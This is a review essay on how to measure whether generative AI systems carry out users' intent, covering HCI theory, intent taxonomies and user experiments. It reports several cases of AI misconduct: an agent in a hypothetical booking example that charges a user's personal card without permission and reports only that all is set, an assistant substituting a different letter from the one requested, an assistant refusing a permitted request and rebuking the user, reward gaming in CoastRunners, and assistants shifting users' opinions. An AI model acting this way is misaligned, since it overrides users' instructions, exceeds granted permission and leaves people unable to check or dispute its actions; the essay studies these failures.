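# Measuring how faithfully generative systems carry out user intent

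## What it means for a generative system to carry out a user's intent

A generative system is software that produces something new, such as a paragraph, a picture, a program or a completed booking, from a person's description of what they want. The system works out how to make it and has to fill in the details that every description leaves out, so a result can be well made and still differ from what the person had in mind. Researchers in human-computer interaction (HCI), the field that studies how people use computers, worked on versions of this problem decades before language models existed, and much of the vocabulary for measuring it comes from them.

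### From commands to outcomes

For most of the history of computing, people got results by specifying operations, such as deleting a word, drawing a line or opening a page. *Interactive AI Alignment* (Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with systems that take a description of the intended outcome and choose the operations themselves. *AI Is First New UI Paradigm in 60 Years* (Nielsen, 2023) places this change in a longer history. From about 1945, users handed in a whole job on punched cards and often collected the printout the next morning. From about 1964, they took turns with the computer, one command at a time. Now they describe a result and leave the steps to the machine. Nielsen asked an image generator for a magazine cover showing a cowboy in a space suit on an airless planet, a job he estimated would have taken hundreds of commands in Photoshop in 2021. The generator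 returned four pictures in a few seconds, but Nielsen did not like the space suits.

Taking turns let the user look at the work after each command and change course, so a half-formed goal was enough to begin with. The newer style puts this at risk, because when the system hides the steps, a user who dislikes the result may not know what to correct. Terry and colleagues point out that database queries in SQL and web pages in HTML already described an outcome and left the procedure to the machine. But those languages accept only what their designers provided for, whereas a request in ordinary words can concern nearly anything, so the system has to guess at much more of it.

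*Direct Manipulation Interfaces* (Hutchins, Hollan and Norman, 1985) describes two gulfs that any user has to cross. The gulf of execution lies between what a user wants and the actions a system offers for getting it. The gulf of evaluation is the effort a user needs to see what the system did and judge whether it met the goal. In the paper's example of the gulf of evaluation, an operator wants to control how fast the water in a tank rises. If the display shows only the current level, the operator has to watch it for a while and work out the rate mentally. Displaying the rate directly narrows the gulf, although it adds no information that the operator couldn't get by watching the level.

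On the execution side, Hutchins and colleagues asked whether the user can say what they want in the system's language at all, and whether they can say it concisely. Designers can bring a language closer to one kind of task, but the language then loses generality, and things outside that task become awkward or impossible to express. Ordinary language seems to escape the trade-off. The trouble is that a short request is often short because of what it omits. "Write me a TODO app", the example of Terry and colleagues, names no programming language, no platform and no features. The user has crossed the gulf of execution with very little effort and has left most of the decisions on the far side. (Later work added a gulf of envisioning, the difficulty of forming a clear request in the first place.)

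Judging the result can also take more effort than before. Most people can tell at a glance whether a picture suits them, but checking that a program does what it should is harder, and someone who did not write the code cannot rely on memory of how it was written. In a later article, *Intent by Discovery*, Nielsen argues that evaluation becomes the bottleneck once execution takes little effort, and that designers should therefore measure how quickly and accurately users can verify a result.

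### What counts as intent

*How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026) takes its definition of intent from the philosophy of mind, in particular from John Searle. A desire or an intention has conditions under which the world satisfies it, just as a belief has conditions under which it is true. The paper therefore defines a user's intent as the conditions a result must meet to give the user what they wanted, whether or not the user stated them. This definition suits measurement because one can check a result against these conditions.

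Carrying out intent becomes difficult when the person who has the intent is separate from the system that acts on it. A person who books their own flight settles the open details along the way and never has to put them into words. A system that books the flight for them must decide whatever they left unsaid. Ram and colleagues distinguish three reasons why a detail might be missing. A traveller who asks for a flight without mentioning seats may be indifferent, may want an aisle seat but have forgotten to say so, or may have no view yet and will form one on learning that the aisle seat costs $30 more.

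The request is the same in all three cases, but the system should respond differently to each. It can choose a default seat for the indifferent traveller, but it should ask the forgetful one for a preference and show the undecided one some options. An evaluator can accept any seat for the indifferent traveller, but should count a window seat as a failure for the forgetful one, even though it contradicts nothing in the request. The undecided traveller has no right answer that can be written down beforehand, so tests that score results against a fixed target are hard to apply.

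Ram and colleagues applied their scheme to 198 papers on interactive AI systems and found that the designs almost never distinguish a tentative preference from a firm commitment. They had to code the intent as each system interpreted it, because nobody can recover a user's state of mind from a published description of a system. Anyone measuring intent faces some form of this problem.

What a person says, what they mean, what they tend to choose and what is good for them can all differ. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six things an AI system might follow: instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences (what a person's behaviour suggests they prefer), informed preferences (what they would want if rational and well informed), interests and moral values. The usual example of the danger of following instructions literally is King Midas,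 who received exactly the golden touch he asked for. Gabriel's modern example is an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners for points and circled to collect them without ever finishing the race.

Suppose a traveller types "get me the cheapest flight to Washington on Thursday".

| What the system follows | What it might book |
|---|---|
| The instruction | The lowest fare of the day, with two stops, landing after the traveller's talk has ended |
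| The intention | A reasonably cheap flight that lands in time for the talk |
| Revealed preference | The airline the traveller always picks, at a higher fare |
| Interest | Perhaps no flight at all, if the traveller is ill and ought to stay at home |

Measuring how faithfully a system carries out intent concerns the user's instruction and intention. Gabriel gives reasons for caution about alternatives such as preferences and interests. Inferring preferences from a person's past choices is unreliable because many different sets of preferences fit the same behaviour, and people also choose things that harm them. Judging someone's interests requires a theory of well-being and somebody to apply it. Gabriel does not conclude that intentions should always take priority, since they can be misinformed or malicious, and ends by favouring principles grounded in values. That argument is about when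 a system ought to comply. A system may be right to refuse a harmful request, but it still has not carried out the user's intent.

The distinction between intentions and preferences is slightly blurred. Gabriel notes that a system may need to understand preferences to grasp an intention at all. For example, a traveller's record of booking aisle seats is decent evidence of what they mean by "the usual", but it shouldn't override a request for "window this time".

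### One user or the average user

AI developers mostly use "alignment" to mean something they do before any particular user arrives. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators compare pairs of outputs, and developers train a reward model to predict which output people prefer, then tune the language model to score well on it. This produces one model fitted to many people's judgements. In *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024) separate the goal of alignment from the question of whom to align with. They reviewed more than 400 papers and observe that much of the research refers to humans in general without naming a group.

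Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that pooling people's preferences serves an "average user" who may not exist. If 60% of annotators like direct answers and 40% like caveats, training on the average favours directness, and the people who wanted caveats get a model that suits them badly. The evidence on whether personalised training fixes this is mixed. Gârbacea cites gains of 15 to 30% on LaMP, a benchmark for personalised models, while *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) points to other studies in which models without personalisation often matched or beat the personalised ones.

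Even a perfect model of one person's tastes would not solve the problem of intent. A traveller who nearly always wants the lowest fare may need to land before noon this Thursday, whatever it costs. In *SPEAR*, a position paper that proposes five principles for AI agents, Long and Chilton (2026) argue more generally that people's intentions are rarely complete or stable in advance, and that users may not know what they want until they see what a system produces. They conclude that alignment also has to happen during the interaction, after the developers have released the model. Like Terry and colleagues, they consider one person using one system to complete one task.

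### Three ways to book a flight

Long and Chilton's running example is a user at Columbia University in New York who wants an "affordable and convenient" flight to a conference in Alexandria, Virginia. There are at least three ways to design a system for this request.

In iterative steering, the user reaches the result through repeated requests, choices or edits, judging each output. For example, the system proposes a flight from LaGuardia to Washington's National airport for under $400, leaving between 9 a.m. and 6 p.m. The user replies that JFK is fine if it saves at least $100, and the system revises its proposal. The user may not have considered how much money would justify the longer trip to JFK until they saw the first proposal. Steering is good at drawing out such conditions, but it requires the user's attention at every turn, and a condition that no proposal touches can stay hidden.

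In a specification design, the user and system agree on an explicit description of the result before the system produces it. Here the user would approve a written list of the fare limit, the acceptable airports, the latest arrival time and the account to charge. In a later article, Nielsen argues that a usable intent needs an outcome, the constraints on it, and a "delegation boundary" that fixes what the system may do, such as buying a ticket or only preparing options. For long jobs, Nielsen recommends a "run contract" that states a cost cap, a time window, what counts as done and what the system must not touch. To specify all this, the user must foresee what will matter, which is hard for the undecided traveller.

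A delegated agent plans and takes many actions between user messages. The user writes "Book my flight for the conference" and hears back when the agent has finished. This design requires the least input from the user and leaves the most for the system to decide. Real products mix the designs. For instance, an agent might draft a list of constraints, wait for approval, and then book the flight.

Long and Chilton describe how delegation can go wrong even when the task succeeds. In their example, an agent finds a suitable flight and tries to pay from the company account, which has expired. It then charges the user's personal card, which is saved on the booking page, without asking, and reports only that the flight is booked and all is set. Long and Chilton argue that the agent treated permission to book as permission to choose how to pay.

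If the user cared which account paid, the booking broke an unstated condition, and this is an ordinary failure of outcome. But the agent is also at fault if the user would have agreed to the personal card when asked. Every condition on the result then holds, but the agent has still made a decision that nobody gave it. The bare report makes things worse, because a user who does not know about the charge cannot dispute it or claim the money back. An evaluator who compared the ticket with the requested dates and fare would record a success. To catch the fault, the evaluator needs a record of what the agent did and a statement of what it had permission to do.

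### The Shneiderman-Maes debate

In a well-known debate at two conferences in 1997, Ben Shneiderman and Pattie Maes argued over whether users should control a system closely or hand work over to it. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) presents excerpts from the debate. Shneiderman argued for direct manipulation, his term for interfaces in which people act on visible objects through quick, reversible steps and see the effect at once. Maes argued for software agents that learn a user's habits and act on the user's behalf.

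Shneiderman based his case on predictability and, above all, on responsibility, arguing that people will answer for an outcome if they can see and control what happens. He showed a display of 4,700 juvenile offenders' records in which a strange line of points looked like a bug but was actually a group of drug arrests from a single day in one county. He argued that nobody could program an agent to anticipate everything people notice by eye. Maes replied that this way of working no longer suited computing. The web was vast, unstructured and always changing, its new users had no training, and people had more to keep track of than they could manage. There were also tasks people would rather not do at all. She said she would not fix a car's engine even if the car had a perfect interface for it.

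Maes and Shneiderman disagreed less than the billing of their debate suggested. Maes called agents a complement to direct manipulation and wanted users to be able to bypass them. Shneiderman conceded "half a point" by accepting adaptive machinery beneath the surface, so long as what users see stays predictable. In one of Maes's systems, users delegated a task to an agent and specified its terms. A student selling a second-hand CD told the agent to ask $12, accept no less than $9, finish within two months and hold the price until near the end.

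Maes also limited her claim to problems in which a mistake does little harm, such as a poor suggestion for a web page, because she thought it would be very hard to build agents that always do the right thing. A present-day agent with access to a payment card is outside that limit. Hutchins and colleagues had doubted that direct manipulation suits everything, since a script handles repetitive work better and descriptions have a power that pointing lacks. The published exchange contains no experiment that compares the two approaches on the same task. Shneiderman ended with a plea for that kind of evidence, from real users doing real tasks.

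### Felt control and actual control

Both debaters tended to blur the difference between having control and feeling in control. Maes said that users "must never feel out of control", and Shneiderman said that a good overview makes people feel in control, so they can take responsibility. In its announcement of the debate, CHI 97 (1997) summarized Shneiderman's view as being that most people want control and a sense of accomplishment, as if one led to the other.

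They can separate. Felt control is the user's own sense of having caused or governed the result. Actual control is the user's ability to determine, inspect, change or stop what the system does. Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026), in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, give examples of a mismatch in each direction. Gamblers bet more when they start the bet themselves, though the odds are the same whoever starts it. And in an earlier experiment that they describe, people who received a lot of help from a computer felt less personal agency even when the help got them to their goal. (Psychologists measure such feelings with questionnaires and also indirectly, through a distortion in perceived time called intentional binding.)

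Practice can produce the same illusion that the gambler has. Hutchins and colleagues quote an expert in the text editor vi who thinks "delete that word", finds that the fingers have typed "dw", and asks what could be more direct. The researchers answer that the gulf is as wide as ever and that the user has learned to cross it without noticing.

The traveller with the personal card is in a similar position. On reading that the flight is booked, this traveller may feel entirely in charge because they gave an order and saw it carried out, yet they lack the one fact they would need to object. Another traveller, whose agent lists every charge and waits for approval, may find the process unsettling but can stop it at any point. A study that asked both travellers how much in control they felt could therefore rank the two systems in the opposite order from a study that counted the charges each traveller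 could have caught.

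## Theories of the gap between intention and outcome

The gulfs of execution and evaluation both assume that users already know what they are trying to do. Donald Norman, who helped to define them, describes interaction as seven stages: the user sets a goal, forms an intention, chooses actions, performs them, and then perceives, interprets and judges the result. HCI researchers mostly took the intention as given, since someone who clicks the "Bold" button has already decided to make the text bold. Someone writing a prompt has far more to decide before anything happens. Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues (2024) argue in *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* that forming the intention has therefore become a separate difficulty. Other researchers place the difficulty elsewhere, and what one should measure depends on where one places it.

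### Envisioning a result

The prompt "Write a toast for Taylor", an example from Subramonyam and colleagues, states little more than a goal. Someone writing the toast by hand would settle many details while working, such as the occasion (a retirement party), a sufficient length (five minutes), and what the audience would like (a joke and a mention of golf). A user who hands over the writing skips the work that would have raised those questions. To get a good toast, they have to envision it, which means thinking through the task and putting what they discover into the prompt.

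The gulf of envisioning comprises three gaps. The capability gap concerns what the task should be. A request to cut a two-page text to one page leaves open what to prioritise and which nuances to keep, and a human writer would make those choices while writing. Familiar tasks can be hard to spell out too. People who can make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich tend to leave out steps when they explain it without making one. The instruction gap concerns how to word the request. Small changes of wording can alter the output a good deal, and the same prompt can produce different outputs, so users find it hard to learn by trial and error which words made the difference. (This claim dates from the models of 2023 and 2024 and may be weaker for current ones.)

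The intentionality gap concerns what output a user should expect. A user who asks for a toast but states only a goal has no picture of a good toast to compare the output with, and will struggle to say whether the model could do better, or how. Subramonyam and colleagues distinguish this from the gulf of evaluation, which comes from unclear feedback. A better display can narrow that gulf, but it won't help a user who has not decided what the toast should be like.

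An evaluator could look for the capability gap by asking people to write a request before and after doing the task by hand, then counting the conditions that appear only in the later version. For the instruction gap, the evaluator could fix the goal, for instance by showing everyone the same target, and see how close their wording gets them to it. For the intentionality gap, the evaluator would need to record, before the output appears, what the user thinks a good result would contain. Other researchers have turned the three gaps into questionnaires.

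Subramonyam and colleagues see two problems with starting from a vague prompt and improving the result over several turns. Reading and revising take time, and people become attached to the first solution they see. A user may polish a mediocre draft of a toast and never consider a different kind. Subramonyam and colleagues suspect that this risk is greatest for users with the least developed intentions. They cite older research on problem solving, including a study in which artists who spent longer handling and rearranging the objects before starting a still life produced work that experts judged more original. Those artists did not use a generative model, and the paper offers a theory and an analysis of existing interfaces, so experiments are still needed to test whether envisioning works better than iterating with a model.

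### Agreeing with the system

Terry and colleagues divide alignment in the interaction between user and system into three parts. Specification alignment is agreement on what to produce. For example, a coding assistant asked to "Write a TODO app" might reply that it will build one in JavaScript and HTML with functions for adding and deleting items, and the user can then object. Process alignment is agreement on how to produce it, such as which code libraries to use. Evaluation alignment means the user can verify the result and, ideally, understand it.

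Separating specification alignment from skill distinguishes faults that a single quality score would merge. An image generator fails at specification alignment if it returns a photorealistic picture that omits half of what the user asked for. If it includes every requested detail but draws them all badly, it interpreted the request correctly and lacked the skill to carry it out. The user should clarify the request in the first case and probably needs a different model in the second.

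Process alignment is the least familiar of the three. Terry and colleagues describe a process gulf, which arises because an AI system may take different steps from a person to reach a result and may represent the material differently. For example, many image generators begin with random noise and refine it into a picture, so a painter who wants to block in the background first has no corresponding step to control.

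A system by Michael Xieyang Liu and colleagues shows one way to bridge the process gulf. Users describe a spreadsheet operation in ordinary language, and a language model writes the code. The system hides the code, since many spreadsheet users could not read it, and a fixed procedure translates it into plain-language steps. Users edit any step that looks wrong, and the model writes new code from the edited version. Terry and colleagues call such steps a surrogate process, a simplified version of the real process that a person can read and change. It helps users both instruct the system and check its work, so the process gulf overlaps both of Norman's gulfs.

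Participants in Liu's user study found the steps useful for understanding the code and for debugging. This is encouraging, but a surrogate such as these steps gives users control only if changing a step changes the result accordingly and leaves the rest alone. Users' opinions of the steps cannot show this, so an evaluator would make edits with known consequences and compare the code before and after.

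A system need not always reach agreement with the user before it acts. Terry and colleagues point out that a coding assistant can often save time by writing something and letting the user correct it, because a bad suggestion is easy to dismiss. They want agreement in advance when an action is expensive, dangerous or impossible to undo. Scoring a system simply by how often it asks for confirmation would therefore be a mistake. They also doubt that design can ever completely close the gulfs for very capable systems. A system with countless uses cannot tell the user about all of them, and people may be unable to check work that exceeds their own expertise.

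All of this concerns a single task. Long and Chilton published SPEAR in October 2026, taking over the three parts and adding two that concern repeated use. (The name stands for specification, process, evaluation, adaptation and recalibration.)

Adaptation is about what an agent should carry forward. Suppose the agent stores the traveller's remark about JFK and the $100 saving as a rule. If the traveller keeps accepting its proposals, the trade-off becomes routine, even after the traveller starts to care more about a short trip to the airport than about the money. The long run of accepted bookings will then look like success. Long and Chilton suggest that the agent ask whether to keep the rule, and that researchers study over time whether earlier choices can still be revised.

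Recalibration is about how people adjust to the agent. After several good bookings, the traveller may read only the summaries, or assume the agent will remember the airport rule next time. Long and Chilton count this as better alignment only if the expectation is true. A traveller who relies on a memory the agent lacks has adapted to the system and is worse off for it. A rise in trust could therefore be a good or a bad sign, so researchers should compare what users expect with what the agent does. Long and Chilton invented their examples, so the paper offers no evidence on how often either problem occurs.

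### Six facets of intent

The taxonomy behind the review by Ram and colleagues describes six facets of intent as a system's design treats it.

| Facet | What can vary | Consequence for an evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Grain | The user gives an end state, a specific operation or a physical demonstration | Decides whether to judge the result or the steps |
| Gap | The details left open are ones the user doesn't care about, hasn't stated or hasn't decided | Decides whether there is a right answer |
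| Explicitness | The user states the intent, or the system infers it from examples or behaviour | An inferred intent needs checking with the user |
| Provenance | The user, the system or both determine the intent | A good match may reflect the system's own suggestion |
| Temporal scope | The system forgets the intent after a turn, lets it fade or keeps it until the user revokes it | Later turns need testing as well as the next one |
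| Commitment | The user has a wish to weigh against others, or a settled intention | Decides whether a missed condition is a failure |

The gap facet is the most useful for measurement. Its three values correspond to the travellers who left out the seat because they did not care, forgot or had not decided.

Ram and colleagues call an intent underconstrained when any reasonable choice will do. In Sonora, a system for building three-dimensional soundscapes, a user can ask aloud for a sound without specifying its volume or where it should come from. Sonora fills in defaults, which the user can change. This works well if the user is indifferent, but people also leave things open because they haven't thought about them, and someone who never noticed there was a choice will not complain about the default.

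An intent is underexpressed when the user knows what they want but has not conveyed it. For example, Gensors lets people describe events for a sensor to watch for. A parent may know exactly what counts as a toddler "getting into mischief" but be unable to list the criteria. The system can propose an interpretation for the parent to correct, ask a diagnostic question, or accept a few example pictures. It can also offer a list of options, but this only helps if the right one is included.

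Intent is indeterminate when the user has not yet decided what they want. With the tool ImaginationVellum, for example, a designer spreads sketches and images over a canvas to find out what they want. The system generates new images from the arrangement, so each choice shapes the next round. Ram and colleagues observe that when a system works by offering options, a different set of options would have produced a different intent. A designer's delight with the result does not show whether they found what they would have wanted anyway or settled on the best of what appeared.

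A question such as "What tone would you like?" gets a useful answer from users who know what they want but forgot to mention it. It irritates users who don't care, and users who can't yet tell what they want can't answer it. Ram and colleagues found that systems most often show users something and ask them to react, even when the users already know what they want and could state it.

They also found that systems seldom represent intent as something users can inspect, revise and reuse, though their discussion acknowledges that many systems store intent in some form and a few display it. Stylette, for instance, turns a goal for the look of a web page into a set of style properties that the user can inspect and apply. Systems rarely let people apply a stored intent to other work or directly correct what the system has inferred from their behaviour, so someone who disagrees with an inference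 usually has to fix its consequences one output at a time.

To address the missing distinction between tentative wishes and firm commitments, Ram and colleagues propose that a system show a preview when a wish is clear but tentative, and act when the user has committed to it. An evaluator also needs to know how firm the wish was. If a traveller says a window seat might be nice and then gets an aisle seat on a much better flight, it would be harsh to record an error.

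The review covers open-ended work such as writing, coding and design, and excludes systems for monitoring or operational control. It therefore provides little evidence about an agent that books flights, and it includes many undecided users partly because of the kinds of task its authors selected.

### Is the intent there to be found?

Most machine-learning methods for vague requests assume that the missing condition exists and that the user could supply it. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning is a formal model that fits much of this work. In it, a person and a machine pursue the same reward, but only the person knows what it is, so the machine has to learn it from what the person does. *Position: Alignment has a Fantasia Problem* (Jo, De Simone and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach as treating intent as "latent but stable".

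Recent work still assumes that the user has a definite intent to recover. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) starts with a complete request, removes details and scores a model on how much it recovers by questioning a simulated user. Training helped models recover more, but those that could choose when to stop asking still missed some details. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026), language models asked questions about a plan for a robot, such as whether it should move all the packages or only some. A DeepSeek model answered for the human, and the questioning models then had to identify the human's true goals. Both designs yield a clear score because there is a known answer to recover.

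Many HCI researchers hold that people form their intent during the interaction. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman made the classic argument that a plan does not determine what a person will do. In Ram and colleagues' summary, people draw on a plan as a resource and depart from it as circumstances unfold. On this view, the traveller had no threshold price for accepting JFK until the question came up.

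Jo and colleagues build on this view to criticise current alignment methods. They take the name from Disney's *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to carry water, falls asleep and wakes to a flood. A user who is still thinking in general terms often phrases a request as an order because a text box encourages this. The assistant then delivers a finished essay, making decisions about structure, tone and argument that the user had not yet made. The paper describes three ways this goes wrong and proposes a measure for each.

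Premature execution means carrying out a request before the user has worked out what they want. Jo and colleagues propose measuring it by summing *e* × (1 − *c*) × *B* over the turns of a conversation, where *e* is how firmly the model committed to a particular result, *c* is how clear the user was at that point, and *B* is how much revision followed. The score is high when the model writes a finished essay for an uncertain user who then rewrites most of it. But if the user accepts a poor draft and revises nothing, *B* and the score are both zero, even though settling for a worse result is one of the harms Jo and colleagues set out to capture.

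False satisfaction means that the user is pleased at the time but worse off later. The measure is the drop in the user's satisfaction between the end of the conversation and some later date, with any rise counted as zero. It requires researchers to contact users again, which they rarely do. It also mixes complaints that the system missed the user's intent with complaints that the result was bad for the user. A manager who discovers a week later that a report omits the point they cared about did not get what they meant. A student who asks for the answers to a problem set, gets them and then fails the exam got what they asked for, but it did not serve their interests.

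Anchoring occurs when an early output limits what the user later considers. Jo and colleagues propose measuring how similar the final text is to each of the model's earlier suggestions, then summing the similarities, weighted by turn. But the final text will also resemble the first draft if that draft was good. To distinguish anchoring from draft quality, an experimenter could randomly assign users different first drafts and see whether their final texts remain different.

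To show that current methods fall short, Jo and colleagues tested CollabLLM and STaR-GATE, two models that earlier researchers had trained to work with users over several turns. They wrote prompts about writing, studying and personal advice, added background information in half the runs, and read the replies. CollabLLM often produced a complete answer before finding out what the user needed. STaR-GATE tended to ask too many questions, and it asked about the user's "social life" when given a paragraph from a children's story to improve.

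In this qualitative test, the researchers invented the users and judged the replies themselves, so it illustrates the failures but doesn't show how common they are or whether real users would mind. Both models are also old, and CollabLLM builds on an open model with eight billion parameters, so current assistants may behave differently.

Jo and colleagues propose that a system should infer which stage of a task the user has reached and adapt its help accordingly, offering outlines and questions early on and full drafts later. The system would ask for more context when the expected harm from a wrong response outweighs the burden of interrupting the user. They leave open how to weigh the two, and acknowledge the risk of paternalism, since many people prefer a quick answer to being made to reflect. They respond more firmly to the suggestion that users should simply learn to write better prompts,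 arguing that training in prompting does not help someone who can't yet tell what kind of help they need.

Machine-learning researchers have begun to address cases where users don't yet know what they want. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks for a personal essay with a "unique tone". When asked what kind of tone, the user can't say, because they haven't yet formed the preference that a clarifying question is meant to uncover. They realise that they want something revealing but restrained only after finding one draft too intimate and the next too distant.

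Kim and colleagues model this gap with a simulated user whose wishes form a tree, from general to specific. The user starts out knowing only the most general wish, for example that a poem should include an animal. If the assistant offers a poem about a dog, the user may realise that they want a pet, and only then can they discover that they want a cat. The user cannot ask for anything they have not discovered, and the assistant is rewarded for each wish it helps them discover. In simulation, this training improved the share of wishes discovered by about 10% over the best alternatives. In a study with 75 crowdworkers, it raised satisfaction and shortened the writing tasks.

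The simulations also favoured assistants that offered concrete options over those that asked open questions, partly because the rules prevent the simulated user from answering an open question about an undiscovered wish. A more basic limitation is that the whole tree of wishes exists before the conversation starts. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their model covers discovery but not construction, in which the assistant could lead users to wishes they were not already disposed towards. The model also assumes that users never abandon a wish once they have found it. Unlike the usual methods, *DiscoverLLM* does not assume that users know their intent, but it still assumes that their intent is fixed.

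### Experiments on changing people's minds

If people partly construct their intent while interacting with a system, its output should be able to change what they want or think. The best evidence concerns opinions. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant configured to favour one side. The assistant affected both the opinions in the posts, as rated by 500 independent judges, and the opinions the writers gave in a survey afterwards.

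Two later experiments with 2,582 participants used biased autocomplete on subjects such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* found that participants' views moved towards the assistant's, and that most did not notice the bias. The same suggestions had less effect when shown as static text, so some of the influence came from writing with them. Warning people about the bias, before or afterwards, did not reduce the shift. The shift was almost half a point on a five-point scale and occurred even among people who accepted none of the suggestions, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

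These results are a problem for any study that asks users at the end whether the output matches their intent. If someone writing an opinion piece has shifted their view towards the text, they will truthfully report that it expresses their view. Ratings of the assistant may not reveal the influence either. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an AI adviser that used personal context changed more of the participants' decisions, with no detectable change in how they rated it. Even without personalisation, 26.7% reconsidered their rankings after talking to an adviser that used established persuasion techniques.

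*When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) examines something closer to intent in this report's sense, because its 360 participants had an instruction for the assistant to carry out. The instruction, which followed a shared history of earlier exchanges, was to write a cancellation letter. In one condition the assistant instead wrote a suspension letter, in line with its understanding of the user from that history, and 75.0% of participants sent it. Eleven of them did so while still giving cancellation as their final intent, but most of the others had changed their stated intent.

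Stated intent reverted in 70.0% of cases when the assistant substituted the letter, but also in 43.3% when it complied, so the substitution does not account for all of that change. The difference of about 27 points is a better estimate of its effect. The experiment supplied the instruction, and people may give up an assigned goal more readily than their own. When the assistant openly resisted, fewer people completed the task, but the letters they sent were faithful to the instruction.

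Yang therefore separates task completion, meaning that an action went ahead, from faithful enactment, meaning that the action carried out the user's current instruction. The results also show a danger in the constructed view, since a designer who believes that instructions are provisional may build an assistant that second-guesses them. In one public report that Yang collected, an assistant refused to write another image prompt because the user had already announced several "final" attempts, and it accused the user of procrastinating. The accusation may well have been right, but the assistant still didn't do what the user asked.

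People may also act on some goals they adopt from a system more than on others. *Optimized but Unowned* (2026) compared goals written by a language model with goals that people wrote for themselves. The model's goals did better on the SMART criteria, a common checklist of qualities such as being specific and measurable. But participants felt less ownership of them, and ownership at the time of writing predicted whether people had taken concrete action two weeks later. This does not prove that ownership caused the action, but it suggests that evaluators should not assume that a more clearly stated goal is a more faithful one.

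*Intention Is All You Need* (Sarkar, 2024) argues that generative AI supplies intentions as well as carrying them out. It cites studies in which people who use generative AI produce more similar work. It also argues that intentions normally grow out of resistance from the material, as when a carpenter has to work with the grain of the wood. A tool that removes all resistance may therefore give people fewer occasions to decide what they want. A study of individual sessions would miss the similarity, because it appears only across many people, each of whom may reasonably feel that the system did as they asked.

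In the opinion experiments, researchers deliberately biased the assistants, and the adviser in *Annie, Are You Okay?* was designed to use persuasion techniques. These studies show that AI output can change what people think and choose, but not how much an ordinary assistant changes what someone wants from an essay or a trip.

### Settled goals and unsettled ones

Many tasks have stable goals. A traveller who is giving a talk at two o'clock needs to land before then, whatever comes up in the conversation, and a programmer who reports a crash wants it to stop. Subramonyam and colleagues accept that envisioning may be unnecessary when a satisfactory answer is enough, and that people have ready routines for tasks they have practised. The STaR-GATE examples also support the view that an assistant wastes the user's time when it insists on exploring a clear request. Only records of use can show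 how often real users change their goal during a session.

Neither view seems likely to be right about every request, or even about the whole of one request. The traveller had settled on an arrival time before the conversation, worked out the airport trade-off during it, and never considered the colour of the plane. It is therefore more useful to examine each condition in a request separately.

The conventional approach works when the condition is settled. Researchers can ask the user for the condition privately before the session, keep it from the system and score the result against it. A simulated user with a hidden target is a fair substitute if it answers as a real person would. Questions about things the user has already made clear should count against the system, and any departure from the condition needs explaining. The evaluator should score completion and faithful enactment separately,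 because a system can send a letter on time but send the wrong one.

When a user forms a requirement while working with a system, scoring the result against what they wanted at the start penalises the system for helping. Scoring it against what they wanted at the end credits the system with satisfying a wish it may have created. Researchers can instead record what the user wants at several points, note who proposed each change, and ask the user again some days later. They can also randomise what the system shows first. If people who saw different first proposals end up wanting different things, the proposals influenced them.

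Influence is not always a fault, though. A traveller who drops the aisle seat on learning that it costs $30 more is responding to relevant information, while one who takes a flight because it was at the top of the list probably is not. An experiment can separate these two kinds of influence by giving everyone the same facts and varying only the order of the options or the default.

All of this requires knowing which conditions are settled, and asking people beforehand only partly solves that problem. Someone who has never thought about the seat may say that any seat is fine and then object to a middle seat in the last row. Before accepting that a user is indifferent, an evaluator should show them a few of the alternatives.

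## Experiments in which people steer a model toward a known target

Evaluators do not need to discover a user's intent if they supply the goal themselves. An experimenter shows people a picture or a piece of text, asks them to make a model reproduce it, and measures how close they get. Because participants do not have to work out what they want, the test mainly measures the instruction gap, which is the difficulty of wording a request.

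### Early tests with image generators

*ArtWhisperer* (Vodrahalli and Zou, 2023) turned this idea into an online game. Players saw a target picture and typed prompts into Stable Diffusion 2.1, an image generator from 2022. After each prompt, they saw the new picture beside the target, with a similarity score out of 100. The score came from CLIP, a neural network that represents images and text as lists of numbers, with similar items close together. Between March and May 2023, about 2,250 players made 51,026 attempts at 191 targets.

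The average score rose from 51.9 at the start to 70.3 at the end, although only 48.6% of edits raised the score. About 10% changed it by less than a point, so roughly four in ten made the picture worse. Players could still make progress because they could see from the score which attempts to build on. They tended to stay close to their first description, even when it worked badly. Different players reached similar scores with quite different wordings.

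Vodrahalli and Zou defined steerability as the expected number of attempts a player needs to reach an adequate score. They sorted scores into five bands, counted how often players moved from one band to another between attempts, and used these rates to simulate how many attempts it takes to reach the top band. The result is easy to interpret, but the calculation assumes that a player's next score depends only on the current one, so someone who has learned from eight failures is treated as having the same prospects as a newcomer with the same score.

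By this measure, pictures of cities and nature were easier to reach than fantasy art. Vodrahalli and Zou suggest this is because players didn't know the artists and styles named in the prompts behind the fantasy pictures. But a target can also be hard to reach because the generator can't draw it, and some of the targets were photographs from Wikipedia. To make a good match possible, the researchers tried 50 random seeds for each target and fixed the most promising one for all players. (A seed determines the noise the generator starts from, so the same prompt gives different pictures with different seeds.) Choosing the seed this way helps, but it doesn't show how much closer players could have come with a perfect prompt.

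Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, used a similar task to study what happens when a model improves. In December 2023 they randomly assigned people to OpenAI's DALL-E 2 or its successor, DALL-E 3, and asked them to copy one of 15 pictures in at least ten attempts. The analysis covers 1,893 people. The researchers scored each prompt by generating ten pictures from it and averaging their similarity to the target, so that one lucky picture would not give the prompt a high score.

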